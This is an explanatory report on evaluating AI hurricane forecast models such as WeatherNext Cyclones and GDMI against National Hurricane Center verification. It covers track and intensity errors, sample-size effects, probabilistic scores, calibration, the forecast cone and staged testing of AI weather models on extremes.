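Alet and colleagues provided a larger body of evidence in their August 2026 *Nature* paper on WeatherNext Cyclones. The system consists of four neural networks of the same design, each with about 180 million parameters. The developers trained each network separately from different random starting values.

The ensemble's members all start from the same ECMWF analysis. They differ partly because they come from different networks and partly because the program feeds 32 random numbers into the network's internal layers at each six-hour step, which slightly changes how the network predicts the next state of the atmosphere.

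The developers made all their design choices using storms from 2022, then tested the system on storms worldwide from 2023 and 2024 and on storms in NHC's two basins from 2025. For each test year, they retrained the networks on data up to the end of the previous year, so no network was tested on storms it had been trained on.

No existing model was best at everything, so the researchers used several for comparison. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was the main baseline for track and HAFS-A for intensity. The third was GenCast, an earlier AI model from Google DeepMind. GenCast's predicted winds are far too weak, so the researchers corrected them first to make it a stronger baseline.

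In the 2023 and 2024 tests, the average track error at five days was 230 km for WeatherNext Cyclones, 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. The claim of an extra day comes from comparing the lead times at which two systems have the same error. ECMWF's ensemble already had an average error of 230 km at about 3.75 days, so the new model's advantage was:

5 days − 3.75 days = 1.25 days, or 30 hours

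The model had an advantage of about 24 hours over GenCast. Its three-day intensity forecasts were on average 3.75 knots closer to the truth than those of HAFS-A.

The paper likens these gains to a decade of progress in physics-based modelling. For track, the authors found that ECMWF's ensemble gained about 22 hours of lead time between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024. They acknowledge that their model benefited from that progress, because it was trained on ECMWF's analyses and starts its forecasts from them.

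The extra day is an advantage over single forecasting systems, and NHC's official forecast was already better than any of the physics-based ones. Google DeepMind's announcement that the model gives forecasters an extra day of accuracy is therefore too generous if it refers to the forecasts that NHC issues. NHC's 2025 table makes it possible to estimate the difference. GDMI's average Atlantic track error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles, and interpolating between the published lead times gives the point at which other forecasts reached the same error:

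| Atlantic track, 2025 | Lead time at which the error was 66.5 nautical miles | GDMI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based model | about 49 hours | about 23 hours |
| Official forecast | about 63 hours | about 9 hours |

The first row agrees well with the paper's claim of a day. The second is closer to the most the model could have added for people who followed NHC's forecasts. NHC's forecasters were already using GDMI during the season, so even the second row doesn't compare forecasting with AI to forecasting without it.

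### How the tested model relates to GDMI

According to a model card that a user posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, WeatherNext Cyclones ran live in 2025 as FNV3, and GDMI was NHC's post-processed version of it. The paper and NHC's table therefore cover the same neural network, but not exactly the same forecasts.

One difference is the tracker, the program that extracts a storm's position, wind speed and size from the network's gridded output. Google DeepMind replaced it on 25 September 2025. Forecasters received output from the older version until then, while the paper's main results use the newer one throughout. Alet and colleagues found that the new tracker noticeably improved intensity forecasts and greatly improved forecasts of how far strong winds extend, so GDMI's 2025 intensity scores probably understate what the newer version can do. The Atlantic season was late,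 with about 70% of its activity after 10 September, so the change may have helped GDMI more there than in the eastern Pacific.

The tests on 2023 and 2024 storms were also reruns. The tracker started from each storm's position in the historical archive, which analysts had compiled with hindsight, whereas in live use it has to start from forecasters' estimate at the time. The authors reduced this advantage by shifting the forecasts to match the live estimates, as NHC does. But a rerun can't reproduce every difficulty of a live season, so the live results for 2025 are an important check on the paper, even though they cover fewer storms.

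NHC's verification reports are not a fully independent check, because Cangialosi and Martinez, who wrote them, are also among the paper's authors, as is Franklin. This overlap matters less than it would in many fields, because NHC's scoring rules are older than the model and the forecasts and best tracks are public, so anyone can recalculate the averages.

### The 2026 season

Local 10 published Franklin's results for the 2026 season up to 6 September, which combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. GDMI again had the lowest track errors of the models he compared, and at five days its error was as much as 30% smaller than NHC's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

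These figures strengthen the case for GDMI's track forecasts, but mainly in the Pacific. An intense El Niño brought a record number of hurricanes there, according to The Straits Times, while KJZZ reports that the first Atlantic hurricane of the season formed only in October. Franklin's sample must therefore consist largely of Pacific storms. GDMI already had a big lead at five days in the eastern Pacific in 2025, when its error was 22% smaller than the official forecast's. The new figures provide little evidence about whether its weaker five-day forecasts in the Atlantic were due to chance.

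Franklin's figures also omit ECMWF's physics-based model and its AI model. According to Lowry, the AI model had matched GDMI on track the year before. GDMI may have been the best track model of 2026, but these figures don't compare it with its closest known rival.

GDMI had substantially lower track errors than any competitor for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in early September. However, its forecasts shifted more from run to run than NHC's did.

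Isaias came a month after Franklin's cut-off. The model from Ferran Alet's team at Google DeepMind had another success with that storm, indicating a week before it formed that it could become a tropical cyclone. Dan Brown of NHC told The Straits Times that the AI models did "quite well for track" during Isaias and seem good at quickly picking up shifts in complicated steering currents. He named DeepMind's model and HCCA as two of the best aids for both track and intensity. NHC has more data than anyone for making that judgment, but Brown gave no error figures. The agency completed its full report on the 2025 season at the end of March 2026, so a comparable report on 2026 is unlikely before spring 2027.

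The 2026 results may also come from a different model. Google DeepMind put a later update, WeatherNext 2, into operation in October 2025, and in 2026 it increased the number of forecasts in each run. If GDMI changed between the two seasons, its results can't simply be combined into one longer record.

### How much one season proves

NHC's five-day comparison for the Atlantic in 2025 has 59 cases, but they come from at most 11 storms, because the season had only 13 named storms and GDMI was missing for the first two. The number of storms is probably lower still, since a storm has to last at least five days to provide even one case. A storm that lasts ten days provides 21 cases, one for every six-hourly forecast in its first five days, so three such storms would be enough to supply the whole sample.

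Errors in successive forecasts of the same storm are correlated. If a model's 0600 UTC forecast has the wrong steering winds for a hurricane, its 1200 UTC forecast will probably have much the same error, because the atmosphere has changed little in between. A single storm can therefore add a long run of large or small errors to a model's average.

Statisticians often estimate the effect of such grouping with a simple formula:

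effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of forecasts, m is the number per storm and r is the correlation between results for the same storm. When two models are compared, each result is the difference between their errors. Suppose the 59 forecasts were split equally among 11 storms, about 5.4 per storm. The sample would then contain as much information as about 19 independent forecasts if r were 0.5, or about 13 if r were 0.8. Both values of r are illustrative, and an uneven split between storms would reduce these equivalents further.

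Rankings from a single season can also be misleading. The two versions of HAFS generally beat the older regional models HWRF and HMON on Atlantic intensity in 2025, but in NHC's comparison covering 2023 to 2025, HWRF and HMON were ahead at most lead times. Improvements in HAFS may explain some of the change. A three-year comparison isn't yet possible for GDMI, which has no live results from before 2025.

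NHC publishes its averages without significance tests. Alet and colleagues test their results with a bootstrap, which estimates how much an average depends on the particular storms in the sample. A computer draws storms at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It includes all the forecasts for each storm it draws, recalculates the difference between the two models, and repeats the process 1,000 times. If one model stays ahead in nearly all the new sets, its lead probably doesn't depend on one or two storms. Drawing individual forecasts instead would treat a storm with 21 forecasts as 21 separate pieces of evidence and make the result look far more certain than it is.

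Some of the paper's scores, such as those for wind probabilities across a whole map, are not based on forecasts paired storm by storm. The paper treats these scores as a time series and widens the margin of error because neighbouring values are similar.

A bootstrap by storm still assumes that storms are independent, although two hurricanes in the same ocean in the same week share much of the same weather. It also becomes unreliable with very few storms, so it would be of limited use on NHC's five-day Atlantic sample for 2025. The paper's sample is larger, with 216 five-day cases from the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in its comparison with regional models for 2023 and 2024.

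Almost all the improvements that Alet and colleagues report were statistically significant at the 5% level in these tests. The model's advantage over HAFS-A on intensity was significant only for forecasts between half a day and 3.25 days ahead. At longer lead times its average error was still lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, HAFS-A had the smaller error at both four and five days.

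## Checking probabilities and warnings of rare events

Forecasts can be very accurate on average over a season and still fail for a storm that hits land. In 2025, NHC set records for the accuracy of its two-day and three-day intensity forecasts in the eastern North Pacific, but Cangialosi and colleagues report that it underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before landfall in southern Mexico that season.

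Rapid intensification accounted for about 10% of NHC's Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Suppose two models each make 100 forecasts with that share of difficult cases:

| | Average error, 90 ordinary cases | Average error, 10 rapid cases | Average error, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 knots | 40 knots | 11.2 knots |
| Model B | 10 knots | 25 knots | 11.5 knots |

Model A has the lower average error because it does slightly better on the many ordinary cases, but Model B would be more useful to someone preparing for a major hurricane. Forecasters therefore need separate scores for rare events and for the probabilities assigned to them.

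### Hits, misses and false alarms

The simplest event scores treat each forecast as a warning or no warning. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 10 turn out to be events, such as rapid intensification. The forecaster warns 20 times and catches 8 of them:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 hits | 12 false alarms | 20 |
| No warning | 2 misses | 78 correct | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

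This forecaster is right in 86 cases out of 100. Someone who never warned at all would be right in 90, so the share of correct forecasts is a poor score for rare events. The usual scores leave out the 78 quiet cases:

- Hit rate = hits / events = 8 / 10 = 0.8
- False alarm ratio = false alarms / warnings = 12 / 20 = 0.6
- Critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) = 8 / 22 = 0.36

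NHC calls the hit rate the probability of detection. Machine-learning researchers call it recall, and their term for the share of warnings that come true, 0.4 here, is precision.

A forecaster can get a perfect hit rate by warning every time, or a low false alarm ratio by warning only in the most obvious cases. The critical success index penalises both habits, but it also depends on how common the events are. If there were 20 events instead of 10, and the forecaster were just as good at distinguishing events from quiet cases, the index would rise from 0.36 to 0.52. A higher index in a season with more rapid intensification therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts improved.

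### What a warning is worth

The critical success index counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but few people who act on warnings would agree. Boarding up a window costs little compared with the damage it prevents, whereas evacuating a hospital is expensive and can harm patients.

Relative economic value takes these differences into account. It assumes that a user can pay a fixed cost for protection, which prevents the whole loss if the event happens. Without forecasts, the user's best policy is either always to pay for protection or never to do so, whichever is cheaper. The value of the forecasts is the saving they bring over that policy, as a share of the saving that perfect forecasts would bring:

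value = (expense without forecasts − expense with forecasts) / (expense without forecasts − expense with perfect forecasts)

The table below applies this to the 100 cases above, for two users who would each lose 1 unit in an unprotected event:

| Expense over 100 cases | Protection costs 0.2 | Protection costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 10 | 10 |
| Always protect | 20 | 50 |
| Follow the warnings | 20 × 0.2 + 2 = 6 | 20 × 0.5 + 2 = 12 |
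| Perfect forecasts | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Value of the warnings | (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5 | (10 − 12) / (10 − 5) = −0.4 |

The warnings give the first user half the benefit of perfect forecasts. The second user would do better to ignore them, because the 12 false alarms cost more than the 8 hits save. The warnings help only the first user, even though their hit rate and false alarm ratio are the same for both.

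These warnings are worth following if protection costs between 2.5% and 40% of the loss. The upper limit is the chance of an event after a warning (8 in 20), and the lower limit is the chance of an event without one (2 in 80). Users whose costs are below the lower limit are better off protecting themselves all the time.

Users need different warning thresholds, and a probability lets each of them choose their own. If the chance of the event is 30%, protection is worthwhile for anyone whose cost of protection is less than 30% of the loss it would prevent. Users can rely on this rule only if the probability is correct.

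Alet and colleagues compared the relative economic value of WeatherNext Cyclones and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and found that WeatherNext Cyclones provided substantially more value at many lead times. A very large ensemble benefits users with cheap protection and enormous potential losses. In their replies in the *Peer Review File*, Alet and colleagues report that if protection costs a thousandth of the loss, 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead have more value than 50 made five days ahead. Such a user should act on a probability of 0.1%, but the smallest nonzero probability that 50 equally weighted forecasts can give is 2%.

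Their calculation makes every system look somewhat better than it would be in practice. For each type of user, they tried all the probability thresholds at which the user could act and reported the one that worked best over the test storms, but real users have to choose a threshold beforehand. The method also doesn't penalize an ensemble whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low, since a different threshold can make up for the error, so other scores are needed to check the probabilities themselves.

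### Scoring a probability

A single probability forecast can rarely be called right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a disturbance a 30% chance of becoming a tropical cyclone and it becomes one, the forecast may still have been good. A score therefore has to cover many forecasts, and it should give forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe.

The Brier score does this for events that either happen or don't. It is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

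Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is 30%. The table shows the score to expect for reporting various probabilities, and what would happen if the score used the plain difference instead of its square:

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
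| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The forecaster gets the best expected result by answering honestly under the Brier score, but by reporting no chance under the plain difference. Statisticians call a score proper if honest reporting gives the best expected result, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to quantities such as wind speed. In effect, it adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold: the chance that the wind will exceed 60 knots, 61 knots and so on. For an ensemble, it is easier to calculate this way:

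CRPS = average distance between members and outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of members

The averages over pairs include each member paired with itself. Take two small ensembles, one with members at 100 and 140 knots and the other at 118 and 122. Both have a mean of 120 knots:

| Members | CRPS if the storm reaches 120 knots | CRPS if the storm reaches 150 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 140 knots | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
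| 118 and 122 knots | 2 − 1 = 1 | 30 − 1 = 29 |

Comparing only the ensemble means would show no difference between the two ensembles. The CRPS rewards the narrow ensemble when it is right and penalises it when it is wrong. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, so an ensemble and a single model run can be scored on the same scale. Alet and colleagues use a version that adjusts for the number of members. For storm positions, they use the energy score, which replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS formula with distances on a map.

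A proper score encourages honest forecasts only of the quantity being scored. Suppose a hurricane is certain to hit exactly one of two towns, and each is equally likely to be hit. If half the members of an ensemble predict hits on both towns and half predict hits on neither, the ensemble gives each town the correct 50% chance. But it also gives a 50% chance that at least one town will be hit, when the true chance is 100%.

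A referee of the *Nature* paper raised this problem because the developers had trained WeatherNext Cyclones to minimise the CRPS at each place and for each variable separately. The developers responded by scoring averages and maximums over areas from about 120 to 3,800 km across. The model beat GenCast, their earlier AI model, in at least 99% of these comparisons. These results are good evidence about large-scale weather, but they don't directly test whether the ensemble gets the combined risk to particular towns right.

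### Calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. To check this, forecasters group cases by the probability they gave (about 10%, about 20% and so on) and count how often the event happened in each group. A reliability diagram plots these frequencies against the forecast probabilities. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and points above it mean the probabilities were too low.

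NHC's genesis forecasts are a good example. Every six hours, its forecasters judge how likely each area of disturbed weather is to become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven, in steps of 10 percentage points. For verification, a cyclone forms when it first appears as one in the best track. Cangialosi and colleagues found these results for 2025:

| | Number of forecasts | Two-day probabilities | Seven-day probabilities |
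|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 664 | Generally good, slightly too low from 70 to 90% | Too low from 10 to 30% |
| Eastern North Pacific | 721 | Generally good | Too low from 10 to 80% |

From 2023 to 2025, the seven-day probabilities were too low across most of the range in both oceans. The bias has lasted for several seasons, so forecasters could correct for it. When the seven-day forecast gives a 30% chance, the real chance is probably somewhat higher.

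Like track errors, forecasts for the same system are not independent. A disturbance that takes a week to develop can receive 28 forecasts, so one unexpected storm can shift several points on the diagram for a single season.

The *Nature* paper has no equivalent test of AI genesis forecasts. A referee asked for one, but the authors declined, arguing that their other scores cover storm formation indirectly and that records of when storms form are particularly unreliable. They did test probabilities for storm tracks and strong winds. WeatherNext Cyclones' track probabilities were more reliable than those from GenCast and ECMWF's ensemble, and its wind probabilities were more reliable than ECMWF's.

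Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In the example with 10 events in 100 cases, a forecaster who said 10% every time would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. One who said 40% in the 20 cases with warnings and 2.5% in the other 80 would also be perfectly calibrated, but would have a better Brier score of 0.0675 because those forecasts distinguish the riskier cases from the safer ones.

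For an ensemble, a quick check of calibration is to compare its spread with its errors:

spread/skill ratio = typical distance of the members from their mean / typical error of the mean

The spread-skill ratio divides the square root of the members' average variance by the root mean square error of the ensemble mean. Both quantities use squares, so large values count for more. If the mean is wrong by 2 knots in one case and 14 in another, its root mean square error is √((4 + 196) / 2) = 10 knots. A spread of 5 knots would then give a ratio of 0.5, meaning the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio above 1 means its spread is too wide.

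The ratio describes only the average. If the spread were 10 knots in both cases, the ratio would be a perfect 1, but the ensemble would not show that the second forecast was riskier than the first.

Too much spread can also distort warnings. Google DeepMind released a smaller version of WeatherNext Cyclones for researchers with less computing power. Its forecasts spread too widely at short lead times, which Alet and colleagues say makes its probabilities of rapid intensification less reliable.

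The probabilities of the rarest events are the hardest to check. If a model assigns an event a 1-in-200 chance, 1,000 independent cases should produce about five events, but luck alone could easily produce two or eight. A thousand-member ensemble can estimate such a probability in one run, but it takes many seasons to find out whether the estimate is correct.

### Who predicted rapid intensification best

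NHC's forecasters have predicted rapid intensification better than the models have. According to the preview by Cangialosi and colleagues, the official forecast for Atlantic storms in 2025 had a higher hit rate and critical success index than any model available in real time, while GDMI only matched the older HWRF.

The official forecast also led on both scores over 2023 to 2025, in the Atlantic and in the eastern North Pacific. NHC then compared average errors in cases where rapid intensification was happening or forecast. In the Atlantic, the official forecast had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, it was among the best up to 36 hours, but some consensus and regional hurricane models did better at longer lead times, where there were few cases.

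GDMI's ordinary result in 2025 seems to conflict with the *Nature* paper, which found that, for a given hit rate, WeatherNext Cyclones often had fewer false alarms than the leading operational models. Part of the explanation may be that GDMI is an ensemble mean. Suppose 10 of its 50 members strengthen a storm by 40 knots in a day and the other 40 strengthen it by 5. The mean rises by only 12 knots, well below the 30 knots that define rapid intensification. If the storm did intensify rapidly, GDMI's forecast would count as a miss, even though the ensemble gave that outcome a 20% chance.

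The paper avoids this loss of information by counting how many ensemble members predict rapid intensification. It treats a share above some threshold as a warning and shows the results for a series of thresholds. A referee suggested showing fewer, but the authors kept them all to avoid picking favourable ones. A forecaster using the ensemble would still have to choose one threshold in advance. The live ensemble also still has only a short record on rapid intensification.

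### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is a bad way to choose a forecaster. Scoring forecasters only on the disasters that occurred rewards those who always predict disaster.

Even a proper score fails under this condition. Take the same 100 cases with 10 events and compare two forecasters, neither of whom can tell the cases apart:

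| Forecaster | Brier score, 10 events only | Brier score, all 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Says 10% every time | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Says 90% every time | 0.01 | 0.73 |

After every disaster, an alarmist looks nearly perfect and an honest forecaster looks incompetent, even though the honest forecaster is far better over all the cases. A forecaster whom the public judges by disasters therefore has to choose between giving honest probabilities and protecting their reputation.

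Evaluators can still focus on extreme events without creating this incentive by selecting cases using only what forecasters knew beforehand. Lerch and colleagues also discuss weighted proper scores, such as a version of the CRPS that counts only thresholds above 100 knots. These scores keep every forecast in the sample, so a forecaster who predicts extreme winds for an ordinary storm gets a worse score.

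NHC's comparison of hit rates has a mild form of the problem, because it includes only storms that did intensify rapidly and so leaves out false alarms about storms that never did. Such a rule can exclude storms like Jerry, which did not strengthen as predicted in 2025. Some of the official forecast's lead could therefore come from predicting rapid intensification more often.

This probably doesn't explain the whole lead. False alarms at other times in the same storms still count, and NHC's separate comparison of average errors includes forecasts of rapid intensification that didn't come true. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts for these storms were still too weak on average, which would be unexpected if the forecasters habitually exaggerated.

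### Storms that a model misses

Scoring only the storms that every model predicted creates the opposite incentive, because a cautious model's average can improve when it fails to predict the difficult ones. A referee of the *Nature* paper therefore asked for each system's hit rate.

The authors accepted that matched comparisons could in principle favour a cautious system. They replied that their tests of economic value include every storm in the archive, whether or not other models predicted it, so a system that missed many storms would lose value. They also argued that a hit rate would be unfair to regional models such as HAFS-A, because operators don't run them for every storm and a forecast that nobody ran would count as a miss.

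The reply answers the objection for the comparison with ECMWF's ensemble, which appears in both kinds of test. It doesn't answer it for HAFS-A, the main rival on intensity, because the tests of economic value leave HAFS-A out. Counting hits only for the occasions on which each model ran would have addressed the authors' own concern about fairness and given the referee the missing figure.

### The forecast cone

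Many people who have never seen a Brier score have seen NHC's forecast cone, which shows the probable path of a storm's centre over the next five days. NHC builds the cone by placing a circle around each forecast position, from 12 to 120 hours ahead, and drawing an outline around all the circles.

According to the National Hurricane Center (NHC), when it introduced the cone in 2002, the radius of each circle in the cone was the average error of its official forecasts over the previous ten years. Since 2007, NHC has used the radius that would have contained two-thirds of the errors over the previous five years. PreventionWeb describes two-thirds as a working compromise between a cone that is too narrow and one that is too broad. For 2026, the Atlantic radii range from 25 nautical miles at 12 hours to 200 at 120 hours. The eastern Pacific radius at 120 hours is 138 nautical miles, because NHC's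 errors there have been smaller.

The cone is a probability forecast. At each lead time, the storm's centre should be inside the circle in two cases out of three, so a storm that leaves the cone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. The chance that the centre will stay inside every circle for five days is lower than two-thirds. But a storm that follows the predicted path too slowly can be outside its 72-hour circle and still inside the cone.

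The cone also shows nothing about how far the storm's winds, rain or flooding will reach. Places well outside it can suffer serious damage.

All storms in the same ocean get circles of the same size, however uncertain their paths are. From 2021 to 2025, NHC's Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate for strong storms than for weak ones, and more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings were in effect. The circles should therefore contain a major hurricane approaching Florida more than two-thirds of the time, and a weak storm far out at sea less often than that. An ensemble can adjust its spread to the storm, but its probabilities need checking before anyone relies on them.

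The 2026 circles also draw on five seasons, of which only 2025 had live AI guidance. If AI models have made official forecasts more accurate, the circles will contain more than two-thirds of the new errors until the older seasons drop out of the calculation.

In 2026, NHC began testing a cone built from ellipses instead of circles. It bases each ellipse's two half-widths on the "90th percentile" of the along-track and cross-track errors, taken separately. NHC says that the storm's centre should be inside each ellipse 90% of the time.

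If NHC uses each percentile directly as a half-width, the ellipses will be too small to contain 90% of storms. Only 90% would fall within the along-track limit, and some of those would be too far to one side. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the ellipse would contain only about 74% of storms, and its half-widths would have to be about 30% longer to contain 90%. NHC may already allow for this in its calculation. Counting the storms that end up inside the experimental ellipses will show whether it does.

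## Testing an AI weather model before operational use

A new AI weather model has no record of live forecasts. An agency can test it on past weather, but the model was trained on much of that weather. Before forecasters rely on the model, developers and agencies therefore test it in stages, starting with past cases kept out of the training data and ending with live forecasts.

### From withheld years to live forecasts

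A neural network can match its training data closely and still fail on new weather. Testing it on withheld cases can reveal this, but only if it hasn't trained on nearly identical ones. Weather changes gradually, so a single withheld day would closely resemble the days before and after it, which would still be in the training data. Developers therefore withhold whole years rather than scattered days.

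The right test years depend on the model's training data. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 178 hurricane-strength tropical cyclones. They used 125 storms from 2021 to 2023 for models trained only on the ERA5 reanalysis, and 53 storms from 2025 for models that were further trained on ECMWF's operational analyses.

Developers can also leak information about the test storms into the model. If they try twenty designs and keep the one that does best on those storms, they have partly fitted the model to them, even though the network never trained on them. Google DeepMind avoided this by settling the design of WeatherNext Cyclones before running the tests.

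A test on withheld years can still overstate a model's skill if the forecasts start from data that forecasters did not have at the time. A reanalysis, for example, can include observations that arrived after the moment it describes. The next stage is therefore to rerun past forecasts from the analysis that existed at the time, allowing for the delay before each forecast would have been ready. Alet and colleagues put that delay at about six and a half hours for WeatherNext Cyclones. The rerun shows whether the model needs cleaner data than it will get in operation, and whether its forecasts would arrive too late to use.

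A live trial beside the existing models removes hindsight, because nobody can adjust a model to suit storms that haven't happened. It also tests the data feeds, computers and forecast delivery. Rerunning the model on past storms would not have revealed that GDMI would be missing for the first storms of 2025. But a live trial is slow, and one season may bring few of the storms that matter most.

Forecasters also need to test whether they can work with the model. At NHC they do this in the Hurricane and Ocean Testbed, which Hogsett and Santos describe as a laboratory and a set of cloud computers where forecasters, researchers and companies try out new tools. For Tropical Storm Gabrielle in 2025, an experimental version of the forecasters' display showed the Google and NOAA ensembles together. In such a trial, forecasters can find that an accurate model's output is hard to read or to compare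 with other guidance.

After these stages, an agency can make the model operational, meaning it commits to running the model on schedule and supporting it. The time this takes varies. NHC plans to evaluate its new wind-probability model internally in 2026, run a public experiment in 2027 and make it operational in 2028. NHC added GDMI to its consensus about a year after GDMI's first live forecasts.

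### Choosing the truth to score against

An AI model picks up the peculiarities of the dataset it learns from. If testers use the same dataset as the truth, the model gets credit for reproducing those peculiarities. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of dataset matters for extremes by counting the heat records of 2022 in two datasets, ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis. They defined a record as any temperature above the highest in ERA5 for the same place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017.

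| Dataset | Heat records over land in 2022 |
|---|---|
| ERA5 | 622,799 |
| ECMWF's operational analysis | 795,818 |
| Both, at the same place and time | 317,268 |

Each grid cell counts separately at each time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of records. Only about half of the records in ERA5 were also records in the operational analysis.

The models' ranking depended on which dataset was used as the truth. Wessel and colleagues tested two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast. Both had been trained further on the operational analysis. With that analysis as the truth, they clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at predicting record-breaking weather. With ERA5 as the truth, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested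 on 2020, beat the physics-based ensemble when ERA5 was the truth but did worst of all the models when the operational analysis was used instead.

The physics-based ensemble has a home advantage too, because ECMWF produces its operational analysis with the same physics-based model.

Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. Neither AI model trained directly on the station measurements, but both analyses draw on them, so the check is not fully independent. Records were still hard to predict. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

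### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Most weather in a year withheld from training is ordinary, so a good score on that year doesn't show how a model would handle an unprecedented event. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

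They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens, so they classified storms in the tropics as strong if their pressure was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to Categories 3 to 5 in ERA5.

| Version | What the researchers removed from the training data |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | All times with a strong tropical cyclone anywhere, 25% of the data |
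| Random | The same amount of data, but no strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones in one ocean | Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific, or in the North Atlantic |

In its final training phase, FourCastNet learns to predict two six-hour steps ahead, so data from 12 hours before a strong storm would have had that storm as the correct answer. The researchers removed those times too, to keep the storms out of training. They then trained each version, including the separate ones for the two oceans, five times from different random starting values, for a total of 25 networks. The test cases were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

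The full and random versions predicted the storms' strengthening fairly well but slightly underestimated it. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, close to that of the strongest tropical storms in its training data. When a storm was already stronger than that at the start of a forecast, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. A shortage of data can't explain the failure, because the random version had trained on just as little.

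Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in 24 hours in 2023. The version of the model trained without strong cyclones predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the version trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, weaker storms, and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others.

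The networks trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better in that ocean than the network trained without strong storms from anywhere. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, the network trained without that ocean's strong storms did about as well as the full version. Training on events elsewhere can therefore prepare a model for an event that is unprecedented in a region, but only if similar processes drive both. All the networks were trained on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but this didn't help because different processes drive those storms.

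The experiment covers a single model, partly because training takes so much computing. One network took about seven days to train on four powerful chips, so all 25 needed the equivalent of about 175 days on those chips. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way. Their test was also severe, since it removed Category 3 and 4 storms from the training data as well as Category 5. A real record-breaking hurricane would probably be only slightly stronger than the strongest storms in a model's training data.

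Alet and colleagues argue that the success of WeatherNext Cyclones challenges the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. But the model's training data included very strong cyclones, so its results don't show whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data, which is the question Sun and colleagues raised.

A storm's path can also be unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, another AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted tracks more accurately overall than physics-based models did, but it did worse than they did on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

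### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on real record-breaking temperatures and winds over land in 2018 and 2020. A value counted as a record if it went beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Counting each grid cell separately, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020.

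One study compared ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast with three AI models that also produce one forecast at a time: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Most of the AI models were more accurate across all weather conditions. For record-breaking weather, the physics-based model had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

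One possible cause is the way such models learn. Many AI models that give a single forecast train by minimising the average squared error, which rewards a forecast in the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose that a certain weather pattern leads to 40°C half the time and 36°C the other half:

| Forecast | Squared error if it reaches 40°C | Squared error if it reaches 36°C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
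| 40°C | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 38°C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The network learns to predict 38°C, although that temperature never occurs. If the old record is 39°C, the network will never predict a new one. The 40°C forecast would still score better in a test on the record days alone, which is the forecaster's dilemma again.

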